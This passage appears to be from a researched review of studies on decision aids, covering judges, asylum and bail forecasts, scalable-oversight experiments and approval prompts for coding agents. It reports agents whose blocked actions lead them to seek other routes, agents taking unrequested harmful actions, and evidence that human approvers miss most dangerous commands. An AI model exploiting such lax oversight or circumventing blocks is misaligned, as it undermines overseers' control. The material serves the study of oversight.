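Later stages add other kinds of help. If the judge departs from the default in a way that looks likely to be a mistake, the software suggests taking more time. The judge can ask why, and can tell the software about something it has missed. Judges can also consult forecasts of what their colleagues would decide, either from a menu of named judges or as an anonymous distribution. (Chen groups these functions into four stages in the 2023 article.)

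Chen gives three reasons for starting by showing judges a prediction of their own decision. First, it should make rulings in similar cases more consistent, because a model of a judge leaves out the judge's day-to-day variation, which is also why the model can outperform the judge. Second, having to depart from a default should make judges think consciously about their decisions. Third, judges who care about being fair should want to live up to their own record.

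The argument about conscious thought is doubtful because it applies only to judges who depart from the default. A judge who accepts the default doesn't have to think any harder than before, and may think less. If a default takes one click to accept and several minutes to replace, a judge with a crowded schedule has a good reason to accept it, as the eye surgeons did with drafted replies.

Self-image could also lead a judge to follow the forecast to feel consistent, or to defy it to feel free, like the givers in the model by Gorny and colleagues. Judges may take particular pride in deciding each case on its merits, so seeing a forecast of their ruling before the hearing could easily offend them.

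According to Chen's slides, a model can predict asylum decisions with 80% accuracy on the day a case opens, before the hearing. Chen treats this as a possible sign that judges aren't paying attention to the individual case. If so, the forecast is likely to be most accurate for the least attentive judges, and showing it to them would repeat the snap judgement they were already inclined to make.

Suppose that the predicted self is also right 80% of the time and that judges give it a weight of 0.3. Out of 1,000 cases, the forecast would differ from the judge's independent ruling in 200, and the display would change 60 rulings. The forecast would help if the judges in those 60 cases had been about to depart from their usual practice because they were tired or annoyed, but if an applicant's testimony had persuaded them, it would make them ignore the evidence. Chen acknowledges that a judge may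 have reliable information that the software lacks, and that the software would then be "steering the decision-maker off course". The planned dialogue is meant to prevent this, but it can begin only after the judge resists the default.

In a World Bank case study, Chen and Manuel Ramos Maqueda report no trial of the predicted self. Their results concern other tools, such as feedback on court delays, which reduced adjournments by 20% in Kenya. They also describe a tool in development that would use a judge's written decisions to predict how that judge would decide a case used in judicial training, and compare the answer with those of other judges. Training seems a sensible place to start, because no one is imprisoned or deported if the forecast sways a judge during an exercise.

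### A model of the whole court

In *Machines Finding Injustice* (2020), the criminologist Hannah Laqueur and the legal scholar Ryan Copus prefer to model a court's pooled decisions, a method they call "synthetic crowdsourcing". They imagine every judge voting on every case several times, in the morning and the afternoon, after a football win and after a defeat. No court could do this in practice, but a model trained on past decisions can estimate the result. If the model predicts that 90% of the judges would grant a claim, a judge who refuses it probably disagrees with most of the court.

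The method relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of fifteen about 79%. If each judge has only a 40% chance, the figures are 35% and 21%, so pooling their votes makes a wrong verdict more likely.

Laqueur and Copus avoid part of this problem by defining an error as a decision that most of the court's judges would consider an error. Under this definition, the court as a whole can never be wrong, but the definition makes sense in areas of law where no later event can test a ruling. Software can compare a prediction that a defendant will be arrested with what happens, but no later event shows whether a workplace was a hostile environment or whether somebody broke a contract. In such cases, a forecast of the verdict may be the only kind of prediction available.

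Copus's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, proposes using models of past decisions to help guide and regulate adjudicators. It uses California parole hearings to demonstrate the potential of synthetic crowdsourcing. Before deciding a case, an adjudicator guided in this way would see a forecast of what their colleagues would decide.

In *Machines Finding Injustice*, the software uses its forecast only after the judge has ruled. It compares the forecast with the ruling and sends the cases where they differ most to an appeal court. Laqueur and Copus argue that this avoids the most serious objections to algorithms in law, because people still decide both the original case and the appeal, and the software only helps to choose which rulings are reviewed.

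This makes the verdict considerably more independent, because the first judge rules without seeing the forecast. The court can then use that independent verdict to train the next model. The forecast can still influence judges, however. Judges who know that unusual rulings attract review may avoid making them, and appeal judges who know why a case has reached them have a hint that most of the court would have ruled differently. As with the flags on Wikipedia, software meant to direct their attention might also affect their judgement. The court could reduce this effect by mixing in some randomly chosen cases and not telling the appeal judges which are which.

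Guiding judges before they rule is more controversial. In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, the philosopher Andrei Poama discusses proposals, including an earlier one by Laqueur and Copus, for judges to adjust their sentences towards the one that other judges would typically give. Poama objects that this is "epistemic free-riding". A typical sentence is informative because many judges have thought about similar cases for themselves. A judge who simply adopts it uses their thinking without adding any, and if every judge did so, the typical sentence would gradually stop reflecting anyone's current judgement.

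### Risk scores and the judges who used them selectively

Many American courts already show judges a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The score doesn't forecast the judge's own decision, but how judges use it shows how they respond to software when someone's freedom is at stake.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. But judges also disregard much of the software's advice. After Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants awaiting trial rose from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the associated recommendations.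 Dividing the actual 4-point rise by 37 gives a weight on the recommendations of about 0.11, well below the typical weight on advice in laboratory experiments.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, which few studies do. Kentucky judges could already see risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also got a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. High-risk cases got no such recommendation, so Albright could compare how decisions changed in the two groups.

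Lenient bail decisions became about 50% more common in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this could have been due to the scores, because the reform also required judges to consider them and some judges had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the scores in about 80% of cases and, after allowing for the rest, attributed an increase of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. (Release rose much less than lenient bail, presumably in part because some defendants would have paid to get out anyway.)

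Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything about them from the score. Albright suggests that following the official recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

A forecast of the judge's own ruling would probably give less protection from blame, since having been predicted to make a decision is a poor excuse for making it. A forecast based on the whole court might give a lot, because a judge who released someone after reading that 90% of colleagues would do the same could reasonably expect their sympathy if it went wrong. The pooled forecast could therefore strongly influence even judges who learned nothing from it about the law or the defendant.

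Chen refers to a study in which decision support increased disparities even though the algorithm's own decisions would have reduced them. The World Bank case study identifies it as a 2019 paper by Albright on the same Kentucky bail reform. Judges there departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores.

Suppose judges would independently have been lenient with 40% of the defendants in each group, and the software recommends leniency for all of them. If the judges give the recommendation a weight of 0.3 for white defendants and 0.15 for Black defendants, leniency rises to 58% and 49%. The software has treated both groups identically, but there is now a gap of 9 percentage points between them, which an average weight would not reveal. The Wikipedia results show the same effect, except that one group fared better and another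 fared worse. An organisation therefore needs to measure the weight separately for each group its reviewers judge.

Chen cites this finding as a reason to prefer the incremental approach. Showing judges how they have ruled in similar cases might well embarrass those who would otherwise treat people unequally. But judges who can selectively ignore a recommendation can also selectively ignore a forecast, for instance by accepting "you will grant this claim" only when they like the applicant. Only an experiment could establish whether appealing to judges' self-image prevents this.

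### Past rulings as a norm

The best argument for using these forecasts in court is that the present system is arbitrary. Laqueur and Copus say a person may face deportation or spend longer in prison because they got the wrong judge at the wrong time. People with similar claims should get similar rulings, and a forecast that leaves out a judge's mood makes consistent rulings more likely.

But a forecast can make rulings more consistent without making them fairer. Chen would remove legally irrelevant facts from the model, but this helps only if the judge has treated the relevant ones without bias. A judge might have granted 60% of asylum claims from one country and 40% of equally strong claims from another. Conditions in the applicant's country are relevant to an asylum claim, so the country stays in the model. If the screen shows only the more likely ruling, it will show "grant" for every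 typical claim from the first country and "deny" for every typical claim from the second. If the judge gives the forecast a weight of 0.5, the grant rates will become 80% and 20%, widening the gap from 20 points to 60. Displaying the percentages would be less crude, but it would still present the original gap to the judge as normal.

Pooling many judges' decisions doesn't remove a bias they share. In a study of New York parole decisions, Laqueur and Copus conservatively estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests, while also removing racial disparities in release. A model of the board's past decisions would have predicted refusal for many people the board could safely have released. Board members who followed those forecasts would have refused these people parole more consistently.

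Attitudes and laws also change, and forecasts from a model trained on old rulings pull new rulings towards the old ones. Laqueur and Copus discuss this danger as "technological–legal lock-in". A judge who would have been the first to take a new view of a kind of persecution would see a forecast based on rulings made before anyone took that view. Retraining can correct the forecast only if enough judges rule against it.

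Judges could find it difficult to depart from a forecast of their own decision if someone tracks how often they do so. Chen suggests assessing judges by comparing their decisions with the forecasts, which would help identify those who are erratic or careless. It would also give every judge a reason to stay close to the forecast, whether or not they believed it. Following the forecast would remain formally optional, but a judge who often departed from it would have to explain why.

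A French justice reform law of March 2019 bans reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. A company that used published French rulings to predict a named judge's decisions would appear to break this law. A model of a court's pooled decisions might not, because it doesn't require the judges' names. The ban protects judges from litigants who want to pick a favourable court and from critics who want to rank them. It also makes it harder for outside researchers to discover when two judges in the same court answer the same question very differently.

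## Studies of people overseeing AI systems

No published trial appears to have shown people overseeing an AI system a forecast of their own verdict. Researchers have instead shown overseers the system's answers, arguments or requests for permission, and measured how often they caught its mistakes. These experiments show how much independent judgement overseers exercise, which in some settings is very little, but they can't establish how an overseer would react to a forecast such as "you are 92% likely to approve".

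### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first of two studies, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, discussed the question with a language model (GPT-3.5), and then estimated the probabilities again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right for each participant. Those answers were predictions about the questions themselves, not about what the participant would decide.

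On average, participants' probability for the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They gave that answer a weight of about 0.6, meaning they moved about 60% of the way from their initial probability to 100%. Someone who began at 50% would typically have ended at 82% if the model was right and 69% if it was wrong. So the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also raised average confidence in the wrong ones.

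Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions on which the model had been wrong. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer this time, so there was no error to catch. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

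Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the answer the model gave (equivalent to going from 50% to 74%, compared with 83% for the other participants), and they were more often right on the questions it got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73% against 69%), and their probability estimates were slightly worse. Reading both sides made people less confident in the model, which was right three times out of four. This could still be worthwhile for a reviewer if a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection.

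### Twenty minutes of research per question

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. GPT-4 supplied an answer and explanation for each question, and its answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants gave one probability before seeing the answer, another after reading it and a third after about 20 minutes of online research.

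The online research left people more confident even in wrong answers, including in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An explanation of a wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who looks up three of them and finds them correct may feel surer of the conclusion even though the mistake is in the fourth. The study can't rule out that the online sources were misleading on these questions, because everyone in the main experiment had read the model's answer before starting the research.

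After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time, one percentage point less than if they had accepted every answer unread. The half who also had a checklist written by GPT-4 were right 73% of the time. They moved as far towards wrong answers as the other participants did, but less far towards right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks would help.

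A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without any AI and also averaged 73%. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that the organisers lost useful evidence by showing the model's answer first. If a researcher who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. An organisation could accept those answers and send the remaining questions to an expert. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right once the researcher has seen the model's answer.

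Recchia and colleagues add that a model's answer may bias overseers even if they haven't seen it. Someone checking whether a powerful model is trustworthy can easily guess what the model would say about itself, and may lean toward that answer before starting the check. A forecast of the verdict could also bias reviewers who haven't seen it, since a programmer who approves nearly every request already has a good idea of what the next forecast would be.

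### When people and AI do better together

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), had more encouraging results. Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

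Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little sign of this. On exam questions testing factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the other task, reading comprehension, conversation length made no difference.

Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination did any harm. It does fit a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. For example, someone who is certain of 30% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time will score 82.5%, beating the model without detecting any of its errors. The advantage disappears once the model correctly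 answers every question the person is certain of.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 did not show this overall loss. The combination typically did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them tended to produce losses on decision tasks and gains on creating content.

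Both results suggest that people benefit from an AI system mainly when the person and the system each have information the other lacks. A forecast built from a reviewer's past verdicts can't supply a fact the reviewer never knew.

### One adviser or two

Researchers testing oversight methods often compare debate between two AI systems with "consultancy", in which a single system recommends one answer to the judge and argues for it. In the usual version, the researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time.

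*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant who is right half the time than with a debate. In one of these, by Khan and colleagues (2024), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A judge who would be right 70% of the time alone, and who gives such a consultant a weight of 0.5, will be right only 60% of the time. With a weight of 1, that falls to 50%.

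More recent experiments with human judges also favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a consultant. The fall with a consultant was largest among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left it at about 50%. But with only about 90 judges in the debate group, 57.6% is not clearly better than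 guessing. The 9-point gap between debate and consultancy in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

Groups did better when judges voted independently after the debate. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to the votes of more confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Discussing the case together did not improve accuracy beyond what people had already gained from reading the debate (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). As with the panels described earlier, the benefit seems to come from combining independent verdicts.

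These comparisons are weak evidence about AI systems that choose their own answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten simply asking a leading model for its own answer. Data from Carro and colleagues may help explain why this is hard. Several commercial models answered the same kind of question correctly about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, so a person who just asked one of them would have easily beaten the human judges. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the model's own answer, and a forecast of the reviewer's verdict doesn't help identify those cases.

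### A predicted rating on the overseer's screen

No one has yet run a trial that shows reviewers a forecast of their own verdict. The closest study is an experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. Some could see another AI model's rating, described on screen as a "predicted rating" that might be wrong.

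The correct ratings came from a group of especially careful human raters, so the displayed rating was close to a guess at what a good reviewer would decide. But it counts as a prediction about the case, because it described the sentence and did not tell participants what they themselves would say.

The AI model was more accurate than the participants overall (87.7% against 75.1%), so the researchers focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident and people were more accurate. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the sentences that the AI had rated correctly, unaided participants were right 71.3% of the time, while those who saw the AI's reasoning and rating were right 86% of the time. Using the unaided group as a hidden-forecast control gives a weight of (0.86 − 0.713)/(1 − 0.713), or 0.51.

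When the AI was wrong, both the same display and a rating shown with only a confidence score made participants significantly less accurate than if they had worked alone. A rating shown by itself had no clear effect. The difference between the two rating displays may be due to chance, but the one with a confidence score closely resembles a forecast such as "92% likely to approve".

Participants did best when they saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found but not its conclusion. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). When the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence rated the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, better than the AI alone.

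In a later round, the same pool of participants had become considerably better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, rating and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A display that proves harmless when an organisation tests it on new reviewers could therefore be harming their work a few months later.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

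Overseers of coding agents have to make many more decisions than the participants in these experiments, and much faster. As mentioned earlier, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Those figures come from a post in which Anthropic explained why it was replacing most of the prompts with automatic checks. Many users had already stopped reading the prompts. According to the post, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

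Most of the commands are harmless, so people could approve 97% of them without being careless. People probably read plans more closely, but the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they read them carefully, because rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way of editing it. Anthropic's documentation lists "No, keep planning" among the replies, which lets the user tell the agent what to change.

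Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command by having a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a second AI model that reviews what the agent wants to do.

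| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Tiredness or habit could explain this fall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Experience also doesn't simply make people passive, since the same paper cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

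### What a planted command can show

Real approval records don't show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody has labelled every command as safe or dangerous. A planted command avoids this problem because its correct answer is known. With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two points either way. It is good evidence that a person clicking through prompts in a session like this will usually miss an obviously dangerous command.

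The experiment is weaker evidence about programmers working on their own code. The testers had no customers or files of their own to lose, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. The experiment also can't show how often agents propose dangerous commands in ordinary use. It compared people with the classifier only on dangerous commands, so it did not measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

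Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of those 7. The requests were few and in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so participants had good reason to stay alert.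 They were also selective, as 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

In another of Yan's groups, a model let 8 of the required actions through and sent the other 10 actions to the participant for approval, including all 7 that went too far. A request for approval was therefore a sign that something might be wrong, yet these participants approved the 7 actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked about everything. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the filtering made people more suspicious. Participants in every group felt they had a high degree of control.

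### Forecasting the approval of a dangerous command

These figures show a problem with judging an approval forecast by its accuracy. A forecast that always predicts approval is right 97% of the time in Claude Code, even though it can't tell deleting a database from listing the files in a folder.

The other problem remains even if the forecast is perfect. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (86%), so a perfect forecast of their verdicts would have displayed a reassuring "approve" beside 910 commands that nobody should run.

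Showing the forecast as a percentage helps only a little. A well-calibrated forecast might read "97% likely to approve" for a typical command and "86% likely to approve" for a dangerous one, a difference that a busy programmer could easily overlook. (The comparison is rough, since the first figure comes from ordinary users and the second from testers.) If the forecast also accounted for session length, it would show about 95% for a dangerous command after 50 prompts, so the percentage would rise as the programmer became less likely to notice the danger.

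A perfect forecast would at least be right about the 143 testers who were going to block the command, but a cruder one would not. Suppose every tester had seen "you will approve" and given it a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier examples. About 57 of the 143 would have approved instead, and the share of dangerous commands blocked would have fallen from 13.6% to about 8%. The forecast's measured accuracy would have risen from 86% to 92%.

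### A classifier that replaces the prompt

Anthropic's classifier judges how risky an action is and whether the user has authorised it, rather than forecasting approval. By default, it blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders. It also blocks uploading code to the shared repository if the user has written "don't push". Permission has to be specific, so telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the code's shared history) lifts the block only if the user also names the branch.

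The table shows how much this differs from predicting what a person will do. The classifier and the tester agreed on only 247 of the 1,053 commands (23%). As a forecast of the testers' verdicts, the classifier would have been far worse than always predicting approval, but it was useful because it disagreed with them. Training it to match users' past approvals would have pushed it towards approving the 800 commands that it blocked and the testers let through.

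The classifier also replaces the permission prompt instead of adding information to it. An action it judges safe goes ahead without a prompt, and after a block the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Ordinary prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The experiment therefore compared a person deciding alone with a machine deciding alone. It can't show whether the testers would have caught more if they had seen the classifier's warning beside the command, or how much weight they would have given it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original announcement, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's systems.

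Software that forecasts people's permission decisions already exists. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be allowed to share in various situations, and built a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of the person's earlier choices. The model is meant to decide on the user's behalf, as in the proposals for acting on predicted approval, so the user would not normally see the forecast. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often granted too much or too little access, and the model learned from those decisions.

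## Trials of when and how a forecast is shown

An organisation that shows its reviewers a forecast must choose when to show it, what it looks like and whether to show it on every case. Researchers have tested these choices by keeping the advice the same and changing only its presentation. Most of the displays were again recommendations or predictions about the case, rather than forecasts of the reviewer's verdict. These trials are therefore better evidence of which designs strengthen or weaken a display's influence than of how much a forecast of the verdict would influence reviewers.

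### Answering before or after seeing the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists the same 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI model flagged a finding when its score for that finding reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the image. The other eight had to record their own answers before the flags appeared, and could then revise them.

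The radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% among those who answered before seeing them. Those who answered first later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI.

Judging by the number of revisions, the radiologists who answered first had reported about 61% of the flagged findings before seeing the flags. With that as the baseline, they gave a flag a weight of about 0.10, while the radiologists who saw it from the start gave it about 0.26. These estimates are rough because the groups were small and contained different people.

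Answering first gave some protection against bad advice. On the findings that experts are least likely to dispute, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. But they were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%). Since the AI was usually right, their overall accuracy was no better (90% against 91%), and the AI alone scored 94%.

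Answering first also preserved each radiologist's independent verdict without detectably increasing the time they took. Those who answered first took a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for the others. But they were less inclined to say the AI had made them faster, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, against 4.2 for the others. They also found the AI useful on fewer images, 17% against 36%.

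The flags made more difference on findings that were not critical to the animal's health, where the two groups reported 76% and 65% of flagged findings, than on critical findings, where they reported 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their results. If it holds, reviewers rely less on a display when the stakes are higher, which would be good for oversight.

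### Whether a first answer becomes an anchor

The radiologists may have revised so little because they were anchored to their own first answers. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of anchoring in 108 computer science researchers, who each reviewed the same invented paper without seeing a forecast or any advice.

The paper the reviewers scored presented its main result in an animated chart. Half of the reviewers saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement from the proposed method. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise. The other half saw the working chart from the start. If first scores act as anchors, the first group's revised scores should have stayed below the second group's scores.

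There was no significant sign of this. The average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, close to the 6.04 given by a second group of reviewers, who had seen the working chart all along (p = 0.61). On its own, this is weak evidence, because the margin of error on the remaining gap is about 0.57 points, larger than the original gap of 0.52. The score for the paper's evidence, which the chart affected most directly, is more convincing. It rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, slightly above the second group's 2.35.

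People can change a recorded answer when they learn a new fact and nobody is to blame for the old answer. The radiologists learned only that a machine's answer differed from theirs. A programmer who has already rejected a change might similarly ignore a forecast of "92% likely to approve" but reconsider after seeing a new test result, which is how a good reviewer should behave.

A reviewer's verdicts on earlier cases can also anchor later ones. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied the decisions of 117 people who reviewed applications to a graduate programme. They trained a model to predict admission decisions without using the order in which reviewers had read the files. After a long run of rejections, the model predicted reviewers' decisions less well, and reviewers seemed more willing to accept weak applicants. In a separate experiment on product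 reviews, agreement with the correct answers rose by 7% when software chose the order of the cases. The software used a forecast of the verdict, but the reviewers never saw it.

### Giving people more time

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, while showing them an AI's prediction. Participants read that the AI was 85% accurate, and it was that accurate in 15 practice cases. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight correct predictions. Participants disagreed with these errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% when they had 25.

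The experiment was small, and the estimated effect of each extra second ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving participants more time on the cases where the AI was least confident. Overall accuracy with the AI stayed between 61.0% and 61.9% however the researchers divided the time, and people without the AI scored 61.9%. The extra time helped with the AI's low-confidence mistakes only when the screen also showed that confidence was low. Accuracy on those cases then rose from 37.5% to 43.8%, compared with 61.8% for people working alone.

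Rastogi and colleagues call participants' tendency to follow wrong predictions "anchoring bias". Collins objects that participants had good reason to follow an AI after reading that it was 85% accurate and seeing it perform that well. If someone is right 62% of the time alone and makes mistakes independently of an AI that is 85% accurate, the AI will be right in 78% of their disagreements. But the AI's actual accuracy in the second experiment was about 60%, which would make it right in only 48% of disagreements. Under these assumptions, participants went wrong because the researchers had misinformed them, rather than through bad reasoning.

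Collins also points out that whenever a design made people less likely to follow wrong predictions, it made them less likely to follow right ones too. Extra time therefore seems to have made people rely less on the predictions without making them better at spotting errors.

This defence is weaker for a forecast of the reviewer's own verdict, because "85% accurate" would then measure how well the software predicts approvals, not how well it judges code.

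### Making people think

Some interfaces make people put in more effort before they can use the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds.

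These obstacles reduced the share of people who followed a wrong identification from 64% to 48%. When the advice was wrong, people who faced an obstacle found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had the AI without obstacles and 49% for people who had no AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from each other. Among people who saw the suggestion at once, adding the AI's confidence also made no significant difference.

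Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was 57% with the obstacles and 56% without them. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right. When a quarter of the advice is wrong, the obstacles prevent about as many mistakes as they cause. If only 3% were wrong, they would prevent about 0.6 mistakes in every 100 cases and cause about 5. They would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did at least eight times as much harm as rejecting good advice, which could well be true of changes to payment code.

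Users also liked the obstacles less and rated these interfaces more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). People resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from the obstacles but wanted to use them less than the simpler designs. For everyone else, success at the whole task when the advice was wrong rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. An organisation that chose the interface its reviewers said they preferred might therefore pick the one with which they missed the most errors.

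A more recent preregistered trial, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), varied how much detail people saw about an AI's advice and whether it came with written explanations. The AI was again right 75% of the time. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

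### Graphics, numbers and advice on request

Changing how a forecast is displayed can weaken its influence without making people work harder. As described earlier, Adomavicius and colleagues reduced the influence of predicted ratings, but did not remove it, by showing them as graphics instead of as numbers on the same scale as the answer. A reviewer who scores proposals out of 10 is therefore probably better off not seeing a predicted score out of 10.

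Another option is to show nothing unless the reviewer asks. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. One group had no chatbot, and another could open one for help with each question if they wished. A third group had to send the chatbot a message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their chatbot only asked questions that encouraged reflection.

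Each scenario contained a detail that should not have affected the answer. The table shows how much that detail changed the median estimate of daily births in the US or the share of people choosing an option.

| Irrelevant detail | No chatbot | On request | Required | Required, reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number (100 or 50,000) shown before estimating births | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
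| Money already spent on a worse venue | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| One unlucky trip on the better route | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| An inferior magazine offer added to the choices | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The required chatbot had the largest effect in every row, whether it helped or hurt. In the question about births, it reduced the weight people gave to a random number from about 0.5 to 0.04, probably because it could supply the correct figure of about 9,900. In the magazine question, it made people more susceptible to the influence of the inferior offer. BIT found that the chatbot could correctly explain how this offer pushes people towards the expensive subscription and still recommend that subscription.

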